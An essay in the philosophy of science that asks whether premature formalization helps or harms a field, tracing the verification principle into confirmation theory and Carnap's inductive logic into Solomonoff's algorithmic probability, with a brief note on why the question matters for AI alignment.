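# Does premature formalization help or harm a field's progress?

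## What formalizing a concept means, and when it is premature

Formalizing a concept means replacing a loose idea with an exact definition, a set of axioms or a mathematical model. Physicists did this with warmth, mathematicians with continuity and probability, and philosophers have tried to do it with meaning, evidence and knowledge. People formalizing a concept often cannot yet tell whether the exact version captures the original idea. Philosophers and scientists have long disagreed about whether to go ahead anyway.

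Supporters of formalization argue that people learn more from an exact statement because it can be shown wrong at a specific point, while defenders of a vague one can always reinterpret it. Opponents reply that once a definition has theorems, textbooks and students around it, researchers may spend decades on the definition and lose sight of the idea. *On Formalization* (Wang, 1955) describes a small example of this disagreement, over the verification principle, which is roughly the doctrine that a statement about the world means something only if some possible observation could bear on it. After several attempts to define "verifiable" exactly had failed, some philosophers concluded that the task needed more formal logic, while others thought that the rough principle expressed a useful attitude and needed no exact definition.

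AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. The question of premature formalization is urgent in this field because central concepts such as agency and goals are still loosely defined, AI systems are improving fast, and researchers must choose which concepts to formalize before anyone is sure how to check the result.

### Kinds of formalization

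The broadest kind of formalization is explication, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's name for replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that serves its purpose better. For example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish, which covered more or less any animal that lives in water, with a narrower one that includes only cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. They needed no formulas for this, and Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, stresses that explication in general does not require a formal language.

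An operational definition ties a concept to a procedure. Mineralogists who follow Friedrich Mohs define one mineral as harder than another if the first scratches the second. This test ranks minerals by hardness, but it doesn't define what it would mean for one to be twice as hard as another. Brun also counts this definition as an explication, so operational definitions and explications overlap.

An axiom system lists the conditions that anything must meet to fall under a concept. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave one for probability in 1933. Each event A gets a number P(A) that is never negative, the event that covers all possible outcomes gets the number 1, and if no two events in a series can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. In *The Desirability of Formalization in Science*, Suppes (1968) recalled that people had been confused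 even about what sort of thing has a probability, and that they saw almost at once that Kolmogorov's axioms were right. But Suppes also granted that the axioms fit things that are not probabilities. For example, a region's share of a country's land meets all three conditions.

A model is a simplified mathematical system that stands in for a real one. The ideal gas, for example, consists of particles that take up no room and do not attract each other. Its pressure P, volume V and temperature T obey the law PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. Real gases follow this law closely at low pressure and less well at high pressure.

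### Carnap's four requirements

In *O explikaci*, the Czech translation of the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap (1968) says that anyone who wants to explicate a word should first say informally which use of it they have in mind, before giving an exact definition. They might say, for instance, that they mean "salt" as cooks use the word and not as chemists do. The explanation is good enough if a listener can predict how the speaker would apply the word in most simple cases. Carnap thought that philosophers often skipped this step and started answering questions such as what causality is, or what life is, before checking that the question was clear.

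The exact concept then has to meet four requirements, each to a sufficient degree. Carnap's example is "warm". Everyday language sorts things into warm and cold, and also describes some things as warmer than others. Physics gives each thing a number, its temperature. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, checks the replacement of "warm" with temperature against each requirement.

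Similarity means that people can use the new concept in most of the cases where they used the old one. If one object feels warmer than another, it usually has the higher temperature. There are exceptions (on a cold morning a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature), and Carnap allows them, even large ones. Exactness requires explicit rules of use, which thermometers provide. To be fruitful, the new concept has to appear in many general statements, which for an empirical concept means laws. Temperature, for example, makes the ideal gas law possible. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap would use it mainly to choose between candidates that meet the other criteria about equally well.

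Carnap did not think that an explication could be correct or incorrect in any strict sense. Because the old concept is inexact, it provides no exact standard for judging the new one. We can only ask how satisfactory the new concept is and whether a rival would serve better. De Benedetto (2023) cites Carnap's later explanation that even exactness is relative to a task. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* supplement on Carnap, several explications of one concept can exist side by side for different purposes.

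### Similarity against fruitfulness

Zoologists could have defined "fish" exactly and still included whales and seals. That definition would have been closer to the everyday word, but it would have supported few laws, because animals that live in water have little else in common. They instead limited the term to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, which share many more properties. This gave up similarity to the everyday concept in exchange for fruitfulness. In Carnap's view, the change did not correct a factual mistake, because "fish" had meant any animal that lives in water, including whales.

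Philosophers call this general conflict the paradox of adequate formalization. An exact concept has to resemble the old idea to count as a formalization of it, but it should also reveal something the old idea did not, which requires it to differ. So a mismatch with the ordinary concept does not show that a formalization is bad. That depends on what people gained and lost by the change.

P. F. Strawson, the best-known critic of explication, thought that explications did not help with typical philosophical problems. He wrote in 1963 that to offer exact scientific concepts to someone puzzled by everyday ones was "to change the subject". Pinder reconstructs the argument with the case of warmth. A plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Nothing can be both, and neither of them seems to have the better claim to be right, so the plate apparently is neither warm nor cold, which is hard to believe.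 If we replace "warm" with "temperature", the puzzle cannot arise, because the plate has one temperature and at least one of the two has misjudged it. But anyone puzzled about warmth still does not know which step of the original argument was wrong, or why it looked right.

Carnap replied by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, which is useful for a hundred jobs. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a microtome instead, and nobody complains that this evades the problem of how to use a pocketknife. The reply is weak because, as Patrick Maher, himself a defender of explication, noted, the bacteriologist never had a question about pocketknives, whereas Strawson's philosopher does have one about ordinary language.

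Pinder's own reading is narrower, and it is solid where Carnap's is not. On Pinder's reading, the objection applies only where the exact concept displaces the old one.

When an informal concept stays in use alongside its formal counterpart, work on the formal one can clarify the informal one. Maher's example is the claim that a law of the form "all F are G" gains support from an F that is G. Stating this claim in a formal theory of confirmation requires specifying the background evidence, which the ordinary sentence leaves out. Maher proved that the formal counterpart is false when there is no background evidence. He then translated the proof back into ordinary terms, so readers can judge it without trusting the formalism, provided they have kept the informal concept.

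### Wrong, premature and idle

A formalization can be wrong, premature or idle, and these are separate properties. It is wrong if it omits or distorts something essential to the concept its makers wanted to capture. Carnap's doubts about correctness do not rule this out, because once the purpose is clear, some features of the concept are essential to that purpose. On Bertrand Russell's theory of descriptions, for example, "the F is G" means that exactly one thing is F and that it is G. Wang mentions "the whale is a mammal" as a sentence that the theory does not fit. On Russell's analysis, it would imply that only one whale exists.

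A formalization is premature if people adopt it before they have a reliable way to tell whether it captures the concept. A premature formalization may still turn out to be right. Russell's theory was wrong about the whale, but it wasn't premature, at least as an account of English, because any competent speaker can test it on examples. Suppes remarked in 1968 that one could sensibly ask for a minimal set of axioms for a branch of classical physics, but that the same request for psychoanalysis had no serious answer. Axioms for psychoanalysis written that year would have been premature even if they were all true.

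An idle formalism is one that few people use, so it neither sharpens anyone's questions nor causes lock-in, in which a field keeps using a formalization whose faults it knows because switching would be difficult. It may still be perfectly sound. In 1936 Alfred Robb published a self-contained axiomatic treatment of the geometry behind special relativity, and three decades later Suppes found that few physicists or philosophers of science seemed aware of such results. The main loss from an idle formalism is its author's time. Wang, who compared many attempts at formalization to taking an airplane to visit a friend in the same town, wrote that the worst that can happen to such theories is "not refutation but neglect". But he also thought that a complicated system becomes a powerful school, whether or not it fits the facts, if a large and energetic group of people enjoy elaborating it. One of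 his examples was the logic of induction, Carnap's own project.

### What Suppes and Wang thought formalization could do

Suppes argued that formalization makes meanings explicit, gives the sciences a common language, strips theories of inessential features, makes disputes more objective, and shows which assumptions a theory needs. His examples are more persuasive than the list. One is early quantum mechanics, which came in two versions, one built on continuous waves and the other on discrete matrices. Physicists argued over which to use until a proof that both have the same mathematical structure made the argument largely pointless.

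Suppes also gives the example of temperature. The physicist Norman Campbell held in 1920 that nobody could measure temperature "fundamentally", meaning without relying on earlier measurements of something else, because temperatures do not add: two volumes of gas at the same temperature do not combine into one that is twice as hot. Two psychologists later took essentially this position about their own field. Suppes answered that one can build a scale without addition, from a relation that holds when the difference between a and b equals the difference between c and d. The axioms for this relation need not mention numbers, and they yield a scale on which only the unit and the zero point are a matter of choice. If t is one such scale, so is αt + β for any positive α. Campbell's mistake lasted for decades because people accepted a claim of impossibility without asking for a proof, not because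 of premature formalism.

Suppes went further and called formalization the only general means of resolving conceptual conflict in science. That is too strong, because physicists evidently resolved a good deal without it. He reports in the same paper that none of the historically important papers on relativity or quantum mechanics in his century was in a clearly formalized mathematical style.

Wang was more doubtful from the start. He quotes Frank Ramsey, who sketched axioms for a theory of probability but declined to work out the logic in detail, saying this would be like calculating a result to seven decimal places when it is valid only to two. Working out the extra digits takes time and leads people to ask pointless questions about them.

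Wang also argued that even in mathematics, a formal system always leaves out part of the intuitive idea. A short proof that goes back to Georg Cantor shows this for the notion of "all classes of positive integers". The classes of positive integers that any given axiom system proves to exist can be listed as C₁, C₂, C₃ and so on. Let K be the class of every number n that does not belong to Cₙ. K differs from C₁ over the number 1, from C₂ over the number 2, and so on, so K is not on the list. Every such system therefore leaves out some class that the intuitive notion includes. Set theory is still among the great successes of formalization, so a formal system can be very useful despite a known gap.

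Despite his doubts, Wang thought that some questions have to wait for an exact definition. Until mathematicians had defined "continuous curve", they could not properly ask whether such a curve can fill a whole square (it can). The question of whether number theory is complete, meaning that its axioms settle every question in it, also had to wait for an exact definition. But Wang did not give formal systems full credit even for the famous theorems about them, such as Kurt Gödel's. He thought that without those systems, mathematicians might have reached essentially the same results in another context, though not in their present form.

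### The comparison that matters

Wang's doubt applies to every historical case. Whether a formalization helped or harmed a field depends on what the field would otherwise have done. Usually it could have stayed informal or formalized later, with better knowledge. An early definition might be better for a field than thirty more years of informal discussion, but worse than a definition written ten years later.

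The comparison makes it harder to argue for either side. Formalization deserves no credit for discoveries that would have come anyway, and no blame for a lack of progress when nobody had a better idea to pursue. Campbell's case shows that informal fields get stuck too. Since nobody can observe how a field would otherwise have developed, the evidence has to be indirect. It can come from people who worked on the same problem informally at the time, or from how quickly the field moved once researchers dropped the framework. The space-filling curve is a very clear case of benefit, of a kind rare outside mathematics, because it is hard to see how anyone could have settled the question without the definition.

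## How the verification principle led to confirmation theory

The verification principle, the rough doctrine that people in Wang's example kept trying to make exact, came from the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists who met in the 1920s and early 1930s. Philosophers usually call its members and allies logical positivists or logical empiricists. Norton (2022), in *Logical Positivism and Logical Empiricism*, traces an early statement of the principle to one member, Friedrich Waismann, who wrote in 1930 that a sentence has no meaning if there is no way to say whether it is true, because "the meaning of a sentence is the method of its verification".

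The positivists wanted to separate science from metaphysics. Carnap's favorite target was Martin Heidegger's sentence "The Nothing itself nothings", which the positivists regarded as empty rather than false. They exempted logic and mathematics, whose sentences they called analytic, meaning roughly true because of what the words mean. They also had political motives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Empiricism*, the movement's leaders thought metaphysical habits of mind supported both the racial hatreds of the day and traditional ideas about men and women.

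The verification principle failed, and some of its proponents went on to develop confirmation theory, the modern study of how evidence supports a hypothesis. It is less clear how much the failure contributed to that work.

### Why scientific laws failed the test

In *The Empiricist Criterion of Meaning*, Hempel (1950) restated the verification principle precisely. An observation sentence describes specific named objects as having or lacking a property that someone could observe directly under suitable circumstances, as in "The Eiffel Tower is taller than the buildings in its vicinity." To have empirical meaning, a sentence must not be analytic, and it must follow logically from a finite, consistent set of observation sentences.

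Scientific laws fail this test. "All bodies expand when heated" covers every body, past and future, so a million observations of expanding bodies do not logically imply it. The principle therefore made the laws of physics meaningless, along with Heidegger's sentence.

It also broke the logical rule that if a sentence is true or false, its denial must be true or false too. "There is at least one unicorn" would follow from a single sighting, so it counts as meaningful. Its denial, "there are no unicorns", is a universal claim, so it counts as meaningless. If the test is instead whether observations could refute a sentence, the denial passes and the original fails. A test that accepts both kinds of sentence still excludes "every substance dissolves in some solvent", which no finite set of observations could prove or refute.

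### Ayer's criterion and Church's counterexample

A. J. Ayer, an English philosopher who had visited the Vienna Circle, proposed a weaker test in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936). It required a factual sentence to help predict observations, but not to follow from them. More exactly, a sentence S passes if there are other premises P such that some observation sentence follows from S and P together but not from P alone. "All bodies expand when heated" passes, because together with "this rod is a body and someone has heated it" it implies that the rod expands.

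But Ayer had put no limit on the other premises. He wanted to exclude sentences like "the absolute is lazy". Combined with the premise "if the absolute is lazy, then this is red", that sentence implies "this is red", which the premise alone does not. So the sentence passes his test, and the same trick works for practically any other. The lecture notes *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004) credit this objection to Isaiah Berlin.

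Ayer's second edition (1946) restricted which premises could be used. A sentence is directly verifiable if it is an observation sentence, or if adding it to some observation sentences lets us deduce a new one. It is indirectly verifiable if adding it to other premises lets us deduce a new observation sentence, provided each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. This blocks Berlin's trick, because the conditional about the lazy absolute meets none of these conditions.

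Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review, showed that the repair excludes almost nothing. Let A, B and C be observation sentences, none of which implies either of the others: "the apple is red", "the ball is soft" and "the water is warm". Let S be any sentence at all. Now build this one:

X = (not-A and B) or (C and not-S)

If S is "the absolute is lazy", X is "Either the apple is not red and the ball is soft, or the water is warm and the absolute is not lazy."

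X is directly verifiable because X and A together imply C, and A alone does not. If we add A, the first half of X is false, so the second half must hold, and C follows.

If we add S to X instead, the second half of X is false, so the first half must be true, and B follows. If X alone does not imply B, then we have used S to deduce a new observation sentence from an approved premise, so S is indirectly verifiable.

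The remaining possibility is that X alone implies B. Then each half of X must imply B, including "C and not-S". Since C alone does not imply B, adding not-S to C lets us deduce a new observation sentence, B, so not-S is directly verifiable. Either way, S or its denial has meaning. If a sentence has meaning whenever its denial does, Ayer's test does not exclude any sentence.

Replying that nonsense cannot take part in a deduction doesn't help Ayer much, because we would have to know which sentences are nonsense before applying the test that was meant to identify them. Hempel did later accept a reply of this kind to some of his own objections to the simpler tests.

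Hempel concluded that no test could tell whether a single sentence had meaning from its logical relations to observation sentences, and tried restricting the vocabulary instead. A sentence would have meaning if one could translate it into a language containing only logical words, words for observable properties, and words defined from these. This excludes "the absolute is perfect", but it also makes "temperature" hard to define. Suppose "x has a temperature of c degrees" means "if a thermometer touches x, it reads c". In standard logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, so an object that no thermometer touches has every temperature at once. To avoid this, one would have to define temperature by what a thermometer *would* read if it touched the object, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of such counterfactual statements.

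This sharpened the vague demand that science should rest on experience into a specific question about counterfactuals, which also mattered for understanding scientific laws. The criterion itself did less well. In remarks added when the essay was reprinted, Hempel wrote that significance belongs at best to whole systems of sentences, and that philosophers should replace it with matters of degree, such as a system's simplicity, its explanatory power and how well the evidence confirms it. He may have been too pessimistic, since Carnap proposed another criterion for individual terms in 1956 that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, survives the best-known counterexamples, perhaps with a small fix.

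### From verification to confirmation

Work on confirmation had begun well before Church's review. In *Testability and Meaning*, published the same year as Ayer's book, Carnap (1936) drew a different lesson from the problem of laws. We cannot verify a law, but we can test its instances, and our confidence grows as more of them turn out as predicted. Carnap thought the same was true of "there is a white sheet of paper on this table". That sentence implies endless predictions about what we would find if we looked again or ran chemical tests, so it too is never completely verified. He concluded that laws and sentences like this one differ only in degree, so he replaced verification with gradually increasing confirmation.

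Carnap doubted that degrees of confirmation could be numbers. He thought it might be better to say only that one sentence is more confirmed than another, and to leave most pairs incomparable. He also did not define what it is for evidence to confirm a hypothesis.

Hempel (1945) set out to supply that definition in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (I.)*. His model was deductive logic, where we can check an argument from its form alone. He hoped for equally formal rules to determine whether a sentence describing the evidence confirms a sentence stating the hypothesis.

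One candidate for a definition of confirmation was Ayer's test of meaning. Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, quoted Ayer's formula as a clear expression of the view that evidence confirms a hypothesis when the hypothesis lets us predict part of the evidence from the rest. The formula had let far too many statements qualify as meaningful, but it was too narrow as a definition of confirmation. Most scientific hypotheses concern things such as magnetism, and no finite set of observations logically implies that a piece of iron is magnetic; observations can only confirm it. To make a prediction, we must therefore first accept "this iron is magnetic" as well confirmed, so the definition is circular.

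### The raven paradox

The other candidate came from Jean Nicod, a French philosopher who died in 1924. Nicod held that a law "all A are B" gains support from an A that is B and loses it from an A that is not B. Hempel added that things that are not A are irrelevant, and applied the criterion to two sentences about ravens:

| Object | "All ravens are black" | "Whatever is not black is not a raven" |
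|---|---|---|
| Black raven | confirms | irrelevant |
| White raven | disconfirms | disconfirms |
| Black shoe | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Green leaf | irrelevant | confirms |

The two sentences are logically equivalent, because both rule out only ravens that are not black. Yet under Nicod's criterion, different evidence supports each. Hempel therefore required that whatever confirms a sentence also confirms every sentence equivalent to it. Without this equivalence condition, a scientist could have good evidence for a prediction under one wording of a law and none under another.

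If we keep both the equivalence condition and Nicod's idea that an A that is B confirms "all A are B", we get a paradox. A green leaf confirms "whatever is not black is not a raven", so it also confirms the equivalent statement "all ravens are black".

Hempel accepted this conclusion and called the sense of paradox an illusion. Suppose a chemist tests the claim that all sodium salts burn yellow by holding a piece of ice in a flame. The flame does not turn yellow, but this seems worthless as evidence. Now suppose the chemist does not know what the object is, sees no yellow, and then finds that it contains no sodium salt. This result does seem to support the claim. Hempel argued that the cases differ only because we already knew what ice contains, and that if we set such knowledge aside, the leaf confirms the law about ravens too. His explanation is plausible for the ice, but it assumes that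 Nicod's idea holds once background knowledge is set aside. Maher later proved, as described above, that in a formal theory of confirmation it can fail even then.

Under Hempel's own definition, roughly, a report confirms a hypothesis if the hypothesis holds among the objects the report mentions. A report about Eve and Frank confirms "everybody likes somebody" if it implies that each of them likes at least one of the two. The definition worked for all sentences of a simple formal language whose basic terms stood for observable properties and relations. Hempel conceded that one could hardly state the more complex scientific theories in such a language.

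Hempel's conditions for any definition of confirmation have probably lasted better than his own definition. One was that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms its logical consequences. This condition cannot hold alongside its converse, that whatever confirms a hypothesis also confirms any stronger one that implies it. The converse can seem just as natural, since observations that support Kepler's laws also seem to support Newton's. But if both held, any observation would confirm any hypothesis. For example, "this is a raven" confirms itself. By the converse, it also confirms "this is a raven and Hooke's law of springs is true". By Hempel's condition, it then confirms Hooke's law.

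Hempel kept the first rule, that evidence confirming a hypothesis also confirms its consequences, but this rule fails too if "confirms" means "makes more probable". Learning that a card drawn from a pack is black raises the probability that it is the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/26, but the probability that it is an ace stays at 1/13. Carnap thought that Hempel had confused raising a hypothesis's probability with making that probability high. Huber (2007), in *Hempel's Logic of Confirmation*, argues instead that Hempel wanted two conflicting concepts, one aiming at true hypotheses and the other at informative ones. On both accounts, Hempel's attempt at an exact definition exposed an ambiguity that is easy to miss in ordinary talk of evidence.

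### Grue

Nelson Goodman, who had suggested the idea behind Hempel's definition to him, later showed that purely formal rules could not work. David Hume had explained predictions by habit, saying that when one kind of event has often followed another, we come to expect it to do so again. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, Goodman (1955) asked which past regularities we should project into the future, since there are always too many to project them all.

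Goodman's example used an invented color word, "grue." A thing is grue if someone examines it before the year 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and so also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, and they have the same logical form. But the first implies that an emerald first dug up in 2101 will be green, while the second implies that it will be blue. Any rule based only on the form of the sentences has to treat the two hypotheses alike.

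We can't exclude "grue" just because its definition mentions a date, since which words look simple depends on which ones we start with. Suppose "bleen" means "blue if examined before 2100, and otherwise green". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", which also mentions a date.

Deductive logic has no such problem, because replacing "green" with "grue" throughout a valid argument never makes it invalid. Hempel's comparison between confirmation and deduction therefore failed on this point. Goodman proposed preferring words that people have often used in past predictions, a rule based on the history of language rather than on logical form.

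### What Bayesians kept

Bayesian confirmation theory, now the main formal approach, says that evidence E confirms hypothesis H if it raises the probability of H, that is, if P(H|E) is greater than P(H). Bayes' theorem gives the new probability:

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E)

The equivalence condition still holds in this theory, because equivalent sentences always have the same probability. A green leaf still confirms that all ravens are black, but only very slightly, as the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson-Lindenbaum had suggested in 1940. Suppose there are 100 ravens and a million things that are not black, and that either all the ravens are black or exactly ten are white, with equal probability. If we pick a raven at random and it is black, the probability that all ravens are black rises from 50% to about 52.6%. If we pick a non-black thing at random and it is not a raven, the probability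 rises to about 50.00025%. Hempel objected that this relies on an assumption about how many things there are of each kind, which may be hard to check for other hypotheses.

Nicod's criterion often holds, but not always. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good described two possible worlds. One has 100 black crows, no other crows and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black crows, one white crow and a million other birds. If we pick a bird at random and it is a black crow, we are probably in the second world, so the black crow is evidence *against* "all crows are black".

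Bayes' theorem does not solve the problem of grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue both predict the emeralds seen so far with certainty, so the evidence does not change the ratio of their probabilities. If we think green is more likely, we must have thought so at the start. Carnap, with his numerical measures, and later Ray Solomonoff, with program length, tried to say where such starting probabilities should come from.

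### How much credit the principle deserves

Much of this would probably have happened without the verification principle. John Maynard Keynes had treated probability as a logical relation between evidence and conclusions in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), and Nicod wrote soon afterwards. Both wrote before Waismann stated the principle. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys published a theory of probability for scientific inference in 1939. When Carnap turned to numerical degrees of confirmation in *On Inductive Logic* (1945), he cited Keynes and Jeffreys.

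Church's counterexample had almost no influence on the origins of confirmation theory, since it appeared four years after Hempel's papers. Carnap turned to confirmation because of an earlier problem, the verification principle's failure to accommodate scientific laws. Recognizing this failure took very little formal work, and Carnap remarked that people had often pointed it out.

Some direct evidence still links the verification principle to confirmation theory. Hempel listed the meaning criterion among five problems that needed an exact concept of confirmation. But it came last on the list, and Hempel said the study grew out of discussions with Paul Oppenheim about scientific laws. According to Hempel, earlier writers had worked mainly on degrees of support and had neglected the question of whether evidence supports a hypothesis at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation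 and Induction* likewise begins its account of attempts to define confirmation with Hempel. The question of whether evidence supports a hypothesis at all led to the raven paradox, and Hosiasson-Lindenbaum's answer to the paradox was a response to Hempel. The positivists' insistence on definitions that cover every case therefore seems to have helped. But the paradox needs no assumption about meaning, so this general insistence deserves more credit than the failed principle.

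On a harsher reading, the whole program was a mistake. Norton calls the principle the most extreme of the Vienna Circle's views and says it reduced much of normal discourse to babble. Hempel's formal work then dealt with languages too simple for real physics. In the 1960s Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend turned to the history of how scientists choose between theories, and Hempel came to see the formal strategy as a dead end, at least for his own work. If they were right, some of the best philosophers of science had spent about two decades on the wrong problem. There was an alternative at the time, because Otto Neurath, a leading member of the Circle, had favored studying how scientists behave.

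The charge of lock-in is weak against the verification principle itself. Carnap gave up strict verification within six years of Waismann's statement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that logical empiricists were the first to make many of the arguments that critics later used against them. The charge is stronger against the search for formal rules of confirmation, which lasted longer and had weaker checks. Everyone in the debate over meaning agreed that the laws of physics had to count as meaningful and "the absolute is perfect" as meaningless, so a bad criterion did not last long. Researchers did not agree on whether a green leaf is evidence that all ravens are black, and Hempel could keep the theory by calling the contrary intuition an illusion.

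## How Carnap's inductive logic led to algorithmic probability

From 1942 until his death in 1970, Carnap worked mainly on inductive logic, the attempt to state by formal rules how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. He had come to think that degrees of confirmation could be expressed as numbers and calculated from the structure of a language. His best-known formula cannot learn the pattern 010101..., however long the pattern continues. Ray Solomonoff, who studied physics at the University of Chicago while Carnap taught there, replaced it with a formula that can learn any pattern a computer can generate. Solomonoff himself described his debt to Carnap, which makes it easier to document than confirmation theory's debt to the verification principle.

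### How Carnap assigned probabilities

Carnap called a complete description of a world a state description. In a language with one predicate, F, and names for three individuals, we can write each state description as a string of three digits, with 1 for an individual that is F and 0 for one that is not. There are eight such strings.

The simplest rule gives each string a probability of 1/8. Suppose the first two individuals turn out to be F. That leaves 111 and 110, which are equally probable, so the chance that the third is F is 1/2, the same as before we looked. In a larger world, the chance that the next individual is F would still be 1/2 after a million Fs in a row. Carnap rejected this rule because nobody who followed it would ever learn from experience.

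His alternative, c\*, starts from structure descriptions, which record only how many individuals are F (here three, two, one or none). Each of the four descriptions gets a probability of 1/4, divided equally among the strings that fit it.

| Number of Fs | Strings | Each string under equal weights | Each string under c\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 111 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 110, 101, 011 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
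| 1 | 100, 010, 001 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 0 | 000 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Under c\*, the first two individuals are both F with probability 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3, and all three are F with probability 1/4. After two Fs, the chance of a third is therefore (1/4) / (1/3) = 3/4. In general, if m of the first n individuals are F, the probability that the next one is F is

(m + 1) / (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which is much older than Carnap's work. It lets us learn because uniform worlds start with a higher probability. The string 111 is the only one with its structure description, while 110 shares one with two other strings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* supplement on Carnap, he offered this preference to replace the old metaphysical principle that nature is uniform.

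Carnap developed c\* mainly as a concrete example and expected that someone might find a better formula. He thought logic should treat all individuals alike, but he saw no obvious reason to give equal weight to structure descriptions, as c\* does, when they differ conspicuously from one another. He wrote that only the consequences of c\* could justify it.

### Two things c\* cannot learn

The predictions of c\* depend on how many Fs there have been, not on their order. After the hundred digits 0101...01, half the digits are 1s, so the chance that the next is a 1 is 51/102, or 1/2. The next digit is 0, and the chance of a 1 after that falls to 51/103, slightly less than 1/2, even though the pattern continues with a 1. More data does not help, because c\* treats all individuals alike. Swapping any two of them leaves a string's probability unchanged, so order cannot matter.

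The formula also gives almost no support to laws. Suppose there are N individuals and the first n are all F. The probability that all N are F is then

(n + 1) / (N + 1)

because c\* gives N Fs in a row a probability of 1/(N + 1) and n Fs in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1). If there are a billion ravens and we have seen a million, all of them black, the probability that every raven is black is about 0.1%. As N grows, it goes to zero. In an infinite universe, then, no finite number of observations gives a law any probability at all.

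Carnap answered that we can do without the law, since we only need to predict the next case. After observing a million black ravens, c\* makes it almost certain that the next one is black. That is enough for many practical purposes, but a physicist may reasonably want to assign a law a nonzero probability.

In 1952 Carnap replaced c\* with a whole family of formulas, the λ-continuum:

(m + λ/2) / (n + λ)

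The number λ sets how slowly we move from an initial probability of 1/2 toward the observed frequency. After eight Fs in ten cases, λ = 2 gives 0.75 (the same as c\*), λ = 10 gives 0.65, and λ = 0 gives the observed frequency, 0.8. But at λ = 0, if the first case is an F, the next F gets probability 1. As λ grows without limit, the probability approaches 1/2 whatever we observe. Carnap at first compared choosing a method to choosing a car, which people replace when they find one they like better. He later wanted more principled grounds for the choice.

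The continuum helped by making an arbitrary choice explicit, but it fixed neither failure. Its formulas all depend only on counts. In *How to confirm “all ravens are black”?*, Li finds that the continuum still fails to confirm the law about ravens.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

In a paper written in the mid-1950s but published only in 1963, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no inductive method of Carnap's kind can meet two conditions he thought a good method should meet. The method should eventually detect any pattern that a computer can generate, because scientists would. A computer should also be able to calculate it, or it would be useless.

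Philosophers now use a simplified form of the proof. Suppose a program takes the digits so far and computes the probability that the next one is 1. We can build a sequence by running this program at each step, then writing 0 if the probability is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. These instructions are themselves a program, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the actual next digit a probability above 1/2, so it never learns the sequence.

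We can try this on c\*. Its first probability is 1/2, so we write 1. The probability rises to 2/3, so we write 0. It returns to 2/4, so we write 1. The result is 101010..., the same kind of alternating pattern that c\* already handled poorly. If we amend c\* to detect this pattern, the same procedure produces another sequence that defeats the amended version.

Carnap replied that he had not designed his published methods for ordered sequences. He also thought an inductive method could ignore many computable patterns. He said no physicist would seriously consider Putnam's example, a law on which the prime-numbered positions are red. He would admit only laws on which each digit depends on a fixed number of digits just before it. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg, whose 2018 dissertation follows the exchange, considers the point about order a weak defense, since Carnap had elsewhere acknowledged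 that inductive logic would need to take order into account. The restriction on laws doesn't rescue c\* either, because it still allows the alternating pattern, in which each digit depends only on the one before.

Putnam thought that prediction needs theories. If scientists always accept the earliest proposed theory that still fits the data, they will eventually settle on the true theory, provided it is computable and someone proposes it. Carnap agreed that theories mattered, and said theoretical language would need a new inductive logic. A formal system can be as hard to refute as a vague idea if its author always calls it provisional. Carnap's student Richard Jeffrey later remarked that Carnap seemed to think arguments for or against his system were likely to be pointless until it was nearly mature, or dead.

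According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam's proof nevertheless became the basis of formal learning theory, the mathematical study of what different methods can learn. This is a good example of sharpening, because Carnap had made degree of confirmation exact enough for Putnam to show which two demands on it conflict.

### Solomonoff's formula

Solomonoff outlined his own approach in a 1960 technical report. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he treated the general problem of induction as one of extending a very long sequence of symbols. One of his proposals used a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program.

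Imagine that we feed this computer random bits, tossing a fair coin each time it reads one. Any particular 20-bit program has a chance of 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, of coming up. The algorithmic probability of a string x is the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p that makes the computer print x, perhaps followed by other digits, except programs that only add bits to one already counted. Here |p| is the length of p in bits. If we have seen x, the probability that y comes next is M(xy) / M(x). Strings with short programs get a high probability, in keeping with the old advice to prefer simple explanations, but longer programs also contribute to the sum.

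Suppose a 20-bit program prints 010101... forever. Then M is at least 2⁻²⁰ for every initial stretch of this sequence. Another program might print the first thousand digits of the pattern and then something else, but it needs extra bits to specify where the pattern changes. If it needs 15 more bits, it has only 1/32,768 of the first program's weight.

This also limits how often the method can go wrong. Whenever it gives the digit that comes next a probability of 1/2 or less, M of the string so far falls by at least half. M starts at no more than 1 and cannot fall below 2⁻²⁰, so this can happen at most 20 times, however long the sequence runs. If the shortest program for a sequence has K bits, the limit is K times.

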